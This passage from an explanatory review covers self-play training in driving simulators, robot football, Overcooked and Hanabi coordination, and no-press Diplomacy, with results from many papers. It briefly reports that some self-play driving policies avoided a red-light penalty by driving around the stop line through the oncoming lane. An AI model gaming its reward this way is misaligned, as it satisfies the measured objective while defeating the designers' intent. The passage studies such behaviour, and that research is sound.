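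| Waymax | Rules, following routes that people drove | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The policy was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, another vehicle swerved into the one the policy was driving, or the scene began with a collision already under way.

These results are good evidence of generalisation to new opponents and environments. Training included neither the rule-based vehicles nor the real cities mapped in nuPlan and Waymax. CARLA is a weaker test of new environments, because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

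The researchers describe some of the tests as driving among people, which is true only in a limited sense. Recordings of real traffic supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the routes, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars' speed, mainly from the distance to the vehicle ahead. None of the benchmarks included a driver trained to make Gigaflow crash, the kind of test that exposed the weakness in KataGo.

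The nuPlan score also provides little evidence about self-play in particular. *CaRL* (2025), a driving policy trained without self-play, scored 93.1 with about a thousandth of the experience. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found that a simple program could do well on the same benchmark by following its lane and checking for collisions.

In another test, Gigaflow controlled every vehicle, with the weights set for safe driving, and averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. This is impressive for a traffic simulator, but the same network drove every vehicle cautiously, so the result doesn't measure how safely it drives among other kinds of drivers.

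### Variety in place of other agents

Gigaflow stores a range of driving styles in one network and selects among them with the reward weights, whereas a league stores each style in a separate network. The learner meets reckless, timid and careless drivers on the same street, and a policy that relied on them all to behave well would crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues credit this variety with making the policy more robust.

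Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested whether random weights produce different behaviour. They trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with collision weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions between vehicles. If weight made no difference, the figure would be about 19%. Careful drivers had only a limited ability to avoid careless ones, so they had a real problem to learn from.

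But random weights were not enough to match Gigaflow. The network from Sisask and colleagues that was safer by most measures scored between 17 and 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. Their network had about a tenth as many parameters, trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, and did not train on CARLA's maps. Gigaflow's advantage could come from any of these differences.

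This kind of variety also has limits. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of Gigaflow's road users have the same steering model and choose destinations the same way, so a "pedestrian" moves like a tiny car. They also share a network. If it misjudges a situation, as KataGo misjudges rings of stones, drivers with different reward weights may all make the same mistake. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, Gigaflow's drivers earn no reward for finding such mistakes.

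Distelzweig and colleagues studied self-play without random weights, rewarding their policy only for reaching its goal and avoiding collisions and road edges. They then tested it and three other kinds of driver in 1,000 difficult scenes with different kinds of traffic, scoring each driver out of 100.

| Driver tested | Among self-play drivers | Among replayed human drivers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
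| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 37.1 | −38% |
| Simple rule-based driver | 20.6 | 12.2 | −41% |
| Rule-based driver that compares 15 options | 29.2 | 20.7 | −29% |
| Network that imitates people | 33.8 | 38.3 | +13% |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy had overfitted to driving among copies of itself. The table only partly supports this. The rule-based drivers' scores fell by similar proportions even though they had never learned from any traffic, so the replayed traffic was probably just harder. Replayed cars follow their recorded paths and don't brake to avoid a crash. The imitating network, which had learned from human driving, was the only one that did better in human traffic, and even there it scored only slightly higher than the self-play policy.

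### Conventions that copies invent

Driving depends heavily on convention, so one would expect self-play to have trouble with it. Gigaflow avoids part of the problem by supplying the conventions. The map shows which way each lane runs, and the reward encourages drivers to follow that direction and stop at red lights. The researchers also mirrored some maps, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic.

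Copies of an agent trained together may learn to avoid one another without learning a convention that the reward leaves out. Sisask and colleagues gave no reward or penalty for yielding at the lines where a side road joins a main road. They then staged 63 meetings between a car on each road. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way, although a human driver would expect the car on the side road to yield. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one meeting.

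Some cars also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light. The penalty applied only when a car crossed a line in its own lane, so they drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to supply the missing conventions with a small amount of human driving data. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play, with a simple reward for reaching the goal safely and a penalty for departing from the imitating network. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty.

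In replayed human traffic, the human data reduced the share of scenes with a collision that was the policy's fault from 2.1% to 0.7%. The remaining crashes were also less severe. In a more detailed comparison, the share above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Without the human data, the policy hurried through narrow gaps and finished its journeys in an average of 38 time steps, compared with 64 when the data was used.

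Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among the replayed drivers, which is the closest thing here to a comparison between self-play and training with other agents. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers, a lower rate than self-play with human data achieved. When copies of the same policy controlled all the cars, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. Training with replayed drivers prepared the policies better for driving among them, but less well for traffic that reacts. Human drivers react too, so neither test shows which policy would be safer on a real road.

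All these driving results come from simulation, where the policies receive the positions of other vehicles instead of working them out from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) brings self-play closer to real use by training a policy on simulated images and then adapting it to real ones. Sisask and colleagues hope to put their policy in a car in Tartu, but consider its collision rate too high for that.

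### Football on real robots

Robot football tests whether skills learned in self-play still work on a real floor, with a real ball and imperfect motors. In 2023, DeepMind transferred a policy trained in simulation, partly by self-play, to small humanoid robots, which then played one-against-one matches.

*Physical Self-Play* (2026), a September announcement from the robotics company Skild AI, describes a similar transfer to a humanoid robot. The company began with a model trained on human videos, simulation and human-controlled robots. The model then played in simulation against recent versions of itself for the equivalent of 140 years, with scoring as its only objective. It could barely walk at first, but it learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle.

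Skild AI showed a video of a robot using the policy in a match. The company did not report a score, the number of attempts or how much skill the robot lost in the transfer to hardware. The video shows that the policy can run on a real humanoid, but not how reliably it plays or how it would do against robots trained by someone else. Skild AI also did not compare self-play with other ways of training the same model, so much of the robot's ability may come from the human data it started with.

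## Overcooked: cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

The driving policies could often stay safe around unfamiliar drivers by keeping out of their way. That isn't enough in a common-payoff game, where two players score only if their actions fit together. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The researchers' goal is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. Some methods train a policy with many partners, others train it in many kitchens, and a more recent method got better results by doing both.

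### Two ways round a kitchen

In a ring-shaped kitchen too narrow for two cooks to pass each other, the cooks face the same problem as the players in MacQueen and Wright's matching game. Both earn 1 if they walk in the same direction and nothing if they block each other.

| | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Walk clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Walk anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

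If a share $p$ of self-play runs settle on clockwise, two policies from separate runs will match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This is also their average score in cross-play. When both directions are equally likely, the average is ½, although every policy plays perfectly with itself. If 90% of runs favoured clockwise, the average would be 0.82, but none of the policies could adapt to a partner who walked the other way. A high cross-play score can therefore mean that policies adapt to each other, or only that they have learned the same convention.

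Once self-play has found one convention, it doesn't reward the policy for trying the other. Suppose that early in training the policy walks clockwise 55% of the time. When it is paired with its copy, walking clockwise earns 0.55 on average and anticlockwise 0.45, so training makes clockwise a little more likely. That widens the gap, and the policy soon walks clockwise every time. From then on, walking anticlockwise earns 0. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a policy whose copy always plays rock is rewarded for switching to paper.

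Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out another difference between cooperation and competition. The minimax guarantee ensures that an opponent's mistake can't hurt a policy designed for the worst case, but a partner's mistake can lower the score for both players. In one of their examples, a program chooses a path that would earn 8 if its human partner played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

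More time together helps if the players adapt in compatible ways. Suppose two cooks meet ten times and one always walks clockwise. A policy that picks its first direction at random and then copies its partner's last choice will match that cook 9.5 times on average. Two of these copying policies paired together average 5 matches, because they match every time if they start in the same direction but otherwise both switch after every round and never match.

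### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that policies could not rely on arbitrary choices. They illustrated the idea with two strangers who each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is a better choice because it is the only one both players can single out.

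Other-play finds this lever by relabelling the game during training. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected score and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. The partner plays under a randomly chosen relabelling, $\phi$, so it is no use agreeing on "the third lever". Other-play can't solve the ring-shaped kitchen, where the two directions are mirror images. Every policy averages ½ there with a partner who is equally likely to be mirrored or not.

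Hu and colleagues applied the method to Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players give limited hints about colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Swapping the colours doesn't change the rules, so each player got its own random colour scheme in every training game.

Ordinary self-play policies averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. One policy hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and barely changed the score with copies. Also training the policies to predict whether a card could be played or discarded raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

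Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot, which had also trained on the extra task, and 9.15 with a self-play bot from earlier work. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with policies that differed from it only in random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of how well it would play with people.

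Other-play does not remove every convention. One of its policies used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works under every colour scheme. Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are hard to compute. They got competitive results without such a list by training a series of policies at the same time, each learning to play with the one before it.

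### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. Both players can see the whole kitchen.

The five standard kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Coordination Ring requires the cooks to go round in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, a wall separates the cooks, so neither can make and deliver a soup alone. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to a different job. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

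Carroll and colleagues trained one policy by self-play and another in a population of similar networks. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two networks to imitate the players, each on half of the recordings. They trained a third policy with one imitator as its partner and used the other imitator in the tests to represent an unfamiliar person.

The self-play and population policies scored very well with partners like themselves, but they had difficulty even matching an imitator's score when paired with the human stand-in. The policy that had trained with an imitator did much better with the stand-in.

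Sixty people then played, each with one of the three policies in all five kitchens. The policy trained with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the best of the others in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out what the self-play policies were doing and adjusted to them. In Coordination Ring, for example, these policies usually kept to one direction of travel and collided with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play policy used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

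The third policy may have succeeded because it learned about people, or because the imitator behaved erratically and so led it into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation less likely, but they suggested training a single policy on arbitrary kitchens to see whether variety would make self-play more viable. Human data matters again in negotiation games such as Diplomacy, but later researchers found they didn't need it in Overcooked.

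### Fictitious co-play and half-trained partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human recordings with a varied population of partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 policies separately by self-play, with different random seeds. Keep three frozen copies of each: one untrained, one fully trained, and one from the point where it earned about half its final reward.
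2. Train a new policy with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies.

The seeds provide different conventions, and the early copies provide different levels of skill. To measure what the early copies contributed, Strouse and colleagues trained another policy with only the fully trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners that neither policy had trained with.

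| Test partner | With early copies | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play policies | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained policies | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The range of skill mattered more than the number of partners. When trained with partners from only four seeds, including their early copies, the method averaged 8.4 deliveries with the imitator, far more than when trained with 32 fully trained partners. Using more than 32 seeds made little difference.

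People stand still much of the time, which expert self-play partners rarely do, so a policy trained only with experts has little practice working around someone who has stopped. But self-reliance also seems to explain part of the method's success, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean good teamwork. In the last row, the method delivered 8.6 soups with a partner who contributed almost nothing.

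In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play policy delivered the most soups on average, and participants preferred it to every alternative, including a policy trained with an imitator of human players. But this was a weak test of training with human data, because the imitator had learned from half the data from just five recorded games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had used.

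All 32 partners also learned from the same reward, so they differed in how they made soup but not in which soup they tried to make. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where the fictitious co-play policy added onions when a person started making tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding partners with preferences that the game does not reward.

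A bigger population of training partners can make adaptation harder to learn. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) used a signalling game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and the other guesses the number. There are 24 ways to match the numbers with the letters, and the guesser has 16 rounds to work out which one its partner uses. As the training population grew, a single policy tended to learn responses that worked passably with everyone. A system that identified the partner's style and switched to a specialist policy did better.

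### One partner in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) in effect ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, they went back to self-play with a single partner but changed the kitchen from game to game.

Let $S(\pi_p,\pi_C,m)$ be the expected total reward when the policy being trained, $\pi_C$, works with partner $\pi_p$ in kitchen $m$. Fictitious co-play keeps the kitchen fixed and averages over a population $P$:

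$$J_{\text{partners}}(\pi_C)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i\sim P}\left[S(\pi_i,\pi_C,m)\right].$$

Cross-environment cooperation keeps the partner as a copy of the learner and averages over a distribution of kitchens $\mathcal{M}$:

$$J_{\text{kitchens}}(\pi_C)=\mathbb{E}_{m_i\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[S(\pi_C,\pi_C,m_i)\right].$$

Training in new kitchens probably prepares a policy for new partners because a habit such as "always walk clockwise" works in only some kitchens, so the policy has to respond to where the pots, ingredients and other cook are. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues found two ordinary self-play policies that walked round the counter in opposite directions and struggled to work together. A cross-environment policy visited both pots and could work with either policy.

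The researchers' program generates kitchens by taking the walls of one of the five standard layouts and placing pots, onions, dishes and delivery points at random. It makes sure the cooks can reach what they need, and rotates some layouts. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens from training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

Cross-environment policies averaged a reward of 131 in cross-play in the standard kitchens. This was more than any single-kitchen method achieved, even though those methods had trained in the kitchens they were tested in. An extra 100 million steps of self-play in the test kitchen raised the cross-environment score further but made the policy worse in new kitchens.

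In 100 other new kitchens, the cross-environment policies still delivered soups, while the fictitious co-play policies scored zero. This result is weak evidence about the value of varied partners, because the fictitious co-play policies had never faced a change of layout in training. A fairer comparison would train a policy with both varied partners and varied kitchens.

### Scores and ratings from people

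Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 each for Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The cross-environment policy scored significantly higher with them than fictitious co-play did. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that mixes random actions into the partner's play and trains the learner to predict what its partner will do. Unlike the cross-environment policy, E3T had trained in the test kitchens.

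When participants answered seven questions about each partner, however, they preferred the cross-environment policies on average, both with and without the extra training in the test kitchen. They found the version without the extra training the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It also collided with them least often.

Jha and colleagues suggest that the policy gives way to people even when this means fewer deliveries, and goes along with a person's plan even when the plan is inefficient. Which policy was the better partner therefore depends on how much one values smooth cooperation relative to more deliveries.

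A later comparison was less favourable to cross-environment training. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained each of the main methods with ten random seeds. The first column below shows the reward that self-play policies earned with copies of themselves, and the other columns show cross-play rewards.

| Kitchen | Self-play with copies | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment | State blocking |
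|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Agents trained by self-play lost 26% of their reward in Cramped Room when paired with a partner from another training run, and 95% in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can complete the task alone. Cross-environment training avoided most of this loss in Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, where it did about as well as fictitious co-play. It did far worse than fictitious co-play in the other two kitchens, despite training for 3 billion steps compared with 30 million. However, the standard version of cross-environment training excludes all these kitchens, so its agents again faced new kitchens as well as new partners.

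State blocking, Kang and colleagues' own method, creates varied partners within a single kitchen. It penalises a partner for approaching certain states, such as a particular stretch of corridor, so that the partner learns another way to do the job. The method also scored highest with 40 human participants. Its settings were tuned for each environment, but the results suggest that if the developer knows which kitchen the policy will be used in, training with well-chosen partners there can help more than billions of training steps in other kitchens.

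### Varying both

A household robot would have to cope with new people and new homes at once. Jha and colleagues tried to prepare a policy for both by combining cross-environment training with E3T's partly random partners. Average reward in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The random actions made learning noisier, and after the same amount of training the policy earned about half as much reward as before.

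Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, had more success with partners that had learned to cook. Their method also has two stages:

1. Train six policies by self-play, each in many generated kitchens, and keep early, middle and late copies of each.
2. Freeze these copies and train a new policy with them, again in many kitchens.

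In the second stage, the policy also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. With $P_{\mathcal{M}}$ as the population from the first stage, training maximises

$$J(\pi_C)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\;\pi_p\sim P_{\mathcal{M}}}\left[S(\pi_p,\pi_C,m)\right]-\lambda L_{\text{pred}}.$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is large when the network gives a low probability to what happens next, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For example, if the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the next state depends on whether the partner puts it in, so the network needs information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Cross-play scores fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, so varied partners were not the only source of the improvement.

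The first test was a foraging task in which two players score only when both stand on the same one of two goals. This is the two-by-two game with walking added. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Self-play across environments handled the moved goals but did worse with a new partner. When partner and positions were both new, it reached only about half the combined method's score. Separate runs settling on different rules for choosing a goal would produce roughly this result, although time spent walking also affects the score.

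In Overcooked, the combined method had the best average cross-play score in both the five standard kitchens and 100 other new ones. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people, who each played one game with each of six policies in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The combined method scored significantly higher than the other five, including cross-environment self-play. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way, so this time the scores and ratings agreed. But the six policies did not include state blocking or E3T, which had scored highest in the 2025 human study.

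The combined policy adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion and could add it to a pot containing two onions or a nearer pot containing one. It usually chose the nearer pot when its partner was well trained, since the partner would probably bring the last onion. It was more likely to choose the fuller pot when its partner was poorly trained, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

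The partners were about as varied as fictitious co-play's population. On a measure of how differently partners acted in the same situation, they scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for that population and 0.43 for the most varied alternative. The advantage seems to come from meeting different partners in many kitchens, together with the prediction task. Extra training may also have helped, because the six partners and the final policy trained for 3 billion steps each. The total of 21 billion is seven times as many as for a single cross-environment policy.

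### How the two findings fit together

The 2025 study appears to show that self-play in varied kitchens is enough for agents to learn to work with unfamiliar partners, while the 2026 study found that agents trained this way still formed conventions. Both can be true, because varying the layout removes some conventions but not others. A habit of using the third square from the left fails as soon as the pot moves, but a rule such as "when there are two equally good goals, choose the one on the left" works in every layout, so training doesn't discourage it. A partner from another training run may have learned to choose the one on the right.

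Jha and colleagues had already found signs of this in a simpler game, in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. Cross-environment policies scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 with partners from other runs. When the researchers added two pink squares, so that a pair could succeed by going to either colour, the score fell to 0.404. Jha and colleagues call the corresponding drop in new layouts "slight", but there too the score fell by more than half. The policies still did better than fictitious co-play, which scored 0.251, so varied environments helped but did not solve the problem.

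Zhang and colleagues found conventions among their cross-environment partners in Overcooked as well. When holding an onion in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, some versions of the partner set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Training in varied kitchens had not settled the choice of direction described at the start of this section. A policy trained with all of these partners has to observe which way its partner goes.

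The standard kitchens may make such choices look less important than they are. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) expanded agents' training to include situations that an unfamiliar partner might cause. They found that most failures with new partners came from a lack of experience with those situations, and concluded that Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. This finding supports the explanation Carroll and colleagues had thought less likely, and helps explain why self-play in many kitchens did so well.

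### Beyond small kitchens

OvercookedV2 includes tasks that a policy can't solve just by having seen every situation. In some, the partners have to establish a way of communicating while they play. Gessler and colleagues conclude that these tasks need new methods that can adapt during the game. Zhang and colleagues propose OvercookedV2 as a next test for their own method.

The human studies of cross-environment training also covered a narrow range of conditions. They used two kitchens, games of 200 time steps and a reward known in advance. Neither partner had to guess what was out of sight or ask what the other was trying to do. The kitchens described as new had the same walls as the standard five and the same recipe. A robot in someone's home would have to find out which meal the person wanted, and it would have more than a few minutes to learn that person's habits. None of these experiments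 tested whether a policy would keep improving with the same partner over days or weeks.

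## Diplomacy: seven players who negotiate

In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, allies share an interest only for a while because they are ultimately rivals, unlike the two cooks in Overcooked, who share a reward for the whole game. Researchers at Meta (then called Facebook) found that self-play alone produced a superhuman program for a two-player version of Diplomacy but a mediocre one for the full game. Adding records of human games to the training largely solved the problem.

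### Where the minimax guarantee stops

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees an expected payoff of at least the minimax value against any opponent. Drabent notes in lecture slides on solving games that all equilibria of such a game have the same value, and that the two players' strategies can come from different equilibria and still form an equilibrium. It is therefore enough for self-play to find any one of them.

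Neither property has to hold once players share some interests. Both ways round the narrow Overcooked kitchen are equilibria, but they don't work if each player picks a different one. Adding players can cause problems even if the payoffs still sum to zero. In MacQueen and Wright's three-player game, two players gained at the expense of the third. A player can still calculate what it could secure in the worst case, but with seven players the worst case is that the other six unite against it. It would then probably lose everything, so the guarantee is almost useless.

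### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game shows how much this can cost. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. In the notation of *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013), an offer of $x$ out of $M$ gives the two players

$$(M-x,\;x)\ \text{ if the responder accepts,}\qquad (0,\;0)\ \text{ if the responder rejects.}$$

Suppose a policy learns to play both proposer and responder by self-play, with $100 to divide in whole dollars. A responder who is offered $1 earns $1 by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so training makes acceptance more likely. Once the responder accepts any offer of at least $1, the proposer does best by offering $1 and keeping $99. Each role's strategy is now a best response to the other's, and further self-play changes nothing.

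*Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) summarises experiments in which people reject offers of 10% about 90% of the time. They usually offer 40–50% themselves, which the other person typically accepts. If people accept $1 no more often than $10, the self-play policy, which offers $1 out of $100, earns at most $9.90 on average. An offer of $45 that people accept nine times in ten would earn $49.50, five times as much.

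The self-play policy has found one of many equilibria. A responder who rejects anything below $40 and a proposer who offers exactly $40 are also best responses to each other, and the same is true of any other threshold. The rules don't determine which threshold people use, and it varies. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) cites a study in the Peruvian Amazon in which the average offer was only 26%.

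According to the notes in *Lecture 06* (2025), Noam Brown, who worked on Meta's Diplomacy programs, thinks people base their intuitions about self-play too heavily on Go and chess. He thinks the real goal may be to find a best response to the population an agent will meet.

### How Diplomacy works

The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, with 75 locations. Of these, 34 are supply centres, which let a player build armies and fleets. Each player starts with three or four centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins. If the survivors agree to a draw, researchers usually score player $i$ as

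$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centres that player controls. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

All players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place needs support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. The scores always add up to 100%, but any two neighbours can do better by working together than by fighting.

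In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal through their moves, such as by supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked.

### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA can't consider them all. In each turn of a self-play game, it does the following:

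1. One network proposes a short list of promising sets of orders for every player.
2. The program treats the turn as a small game in itself. It calculates an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders, using a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are.
3. It looks for better orders by changing those of neighbouring units in a promising set. If a changed set does better against the equilibrium, the program adds it to the list and calculates again.
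4. It usually plays from the equilibrium, with some random exploration. Training moves the first network towards the equilibrium orders and the second towards the equilibrium's value.

This method resembles AlphaZero, but it calculates an equilibrium instead of using tree search. The third step matters because good orders are easy to miss. In one position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries.

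The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria. Top players from an online Diplomacy site could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction to reduce the effect of chance. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side.

Like KataGo, DORA beat the best people without having reached equilibrium. The researchers froze it and trained an attacker against it, starting from DORA's own networks. The attacker won 90.5% of games, and still won 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra orders during play.

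### One against six, and six against one

On the full board, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another, then reversed the numbers. They compared DORA with three agents that had learned from people:

- DipNet, from Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, imitates the players in a collection of more than 150,000 human games.
- SearchBot adds a one-turn search to imitation. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report that it ranked in the top 2% of human players on a Diplomacy site.
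- The third agent started from networks trained on human games, then improved its judgement of positions through self-play. Its proposals for orders in those games continued to come from the human data.

The researchers also tested a second DORA that differed only in its random seed.

| Other agent | One DORA's score among six of them | Their score alone among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
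| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Self-play from human games | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot scores almost nothing among six DORAs, and a lone DORA scores less than 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, against six SearchBots. Neither agent is therefore simply stronger than the other. The six copies share the same expectations about who supports whom, and the outsider's orders don't fit them.

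Two players who would both gain by attacking a third still have to settle which of them moves, which supports, and where on the map. A support order works only if it matches the move exactly, so an arrangement can be stable among players who expect it but useless to a player who expects a different one. The second DORA is the clearest evidence for this explanation, because it used the same method and had no human habits that could interfere.

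DORA's poor results could also come partly from unfamiliar positions, as happened in Overcooked. Other agents' habits lead to positions that DORA rarely reached when playing copies of itself, so it may have judged those positions badly whatever its conventions. These scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

The starting point clearly mattered. The agent that began from human games scored 36.3% alone among six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. It still played enough like a human to cooperate with SearchBot, and self-play made it stronger. But it did nearly as badly among DORAs as SearchBot did.

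### Adding a penalty for unhuman play

An agent that only starts from human games can drift away from them during self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this with a penalty that lasts throughout training. They first trained a policy, $\tau$, to imitate people. During self-play, player $i$ with policy $\pi_i$ then tries to maximise

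$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)=\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score when the others play $\pi_{-i}$, and the second term is a penalty that measures how far the player departs from human play. DeepNash's penalty in Stratego has the same form, but its reference policy keeps changing, while the one used here stays fixed. The penalty in Diplomacy is meant to keep the player compatible with people, whereas AlphaStar's similar penalty served mainly to keep it exploring useful strategies.

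The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. For fixed estimates $Q(a)$ of the score from each action, the best policy is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. For example, people might support a neighbour 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time in a position where supporting has an expected score of 25% and attacking has one of 30%.

| Weight on the penalty, λ | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|
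| Very large | 20% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% |

With a very large weight, the agent copies people, including their mistakes. With a weight of zero, nothing keeps self-play near human conventions. In between, the agent corrects serious human mistakes but follows human habits when the alternatives are about as good. Playing with certainty an order that people give once in a million times incurs a penalty of about $13.8\lambda$. This is more than the value of winning the game at a weight of 0.1, but negligible at 0.0001.

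Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, doesn't use one weight for everybody:

1. As in DORA, a network proposes orders for each player, and a second network estimates the value of positions.
2. Diplodocus repeatedly simulates the turn. In each repetition, every player draws a weight at random, so the simulated population includes some players who stick closely to human habits and others who mostly play for the best result.
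3. The average result of the simulation gives a prediction of what everyone will do. In training, both networks learn from it.
4. In a real game, Diplodocus predicts the other players with this mixture but chooses its own orders with a low weight, usually 0.0001.

The last step lets the agent expect human behaviour from others without having to imitate it. The ultimatum game also requires this ability, because a good proposer needs to predict that people will reject an offer of $10, whether or not it would do so itself.

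### The tournament with people

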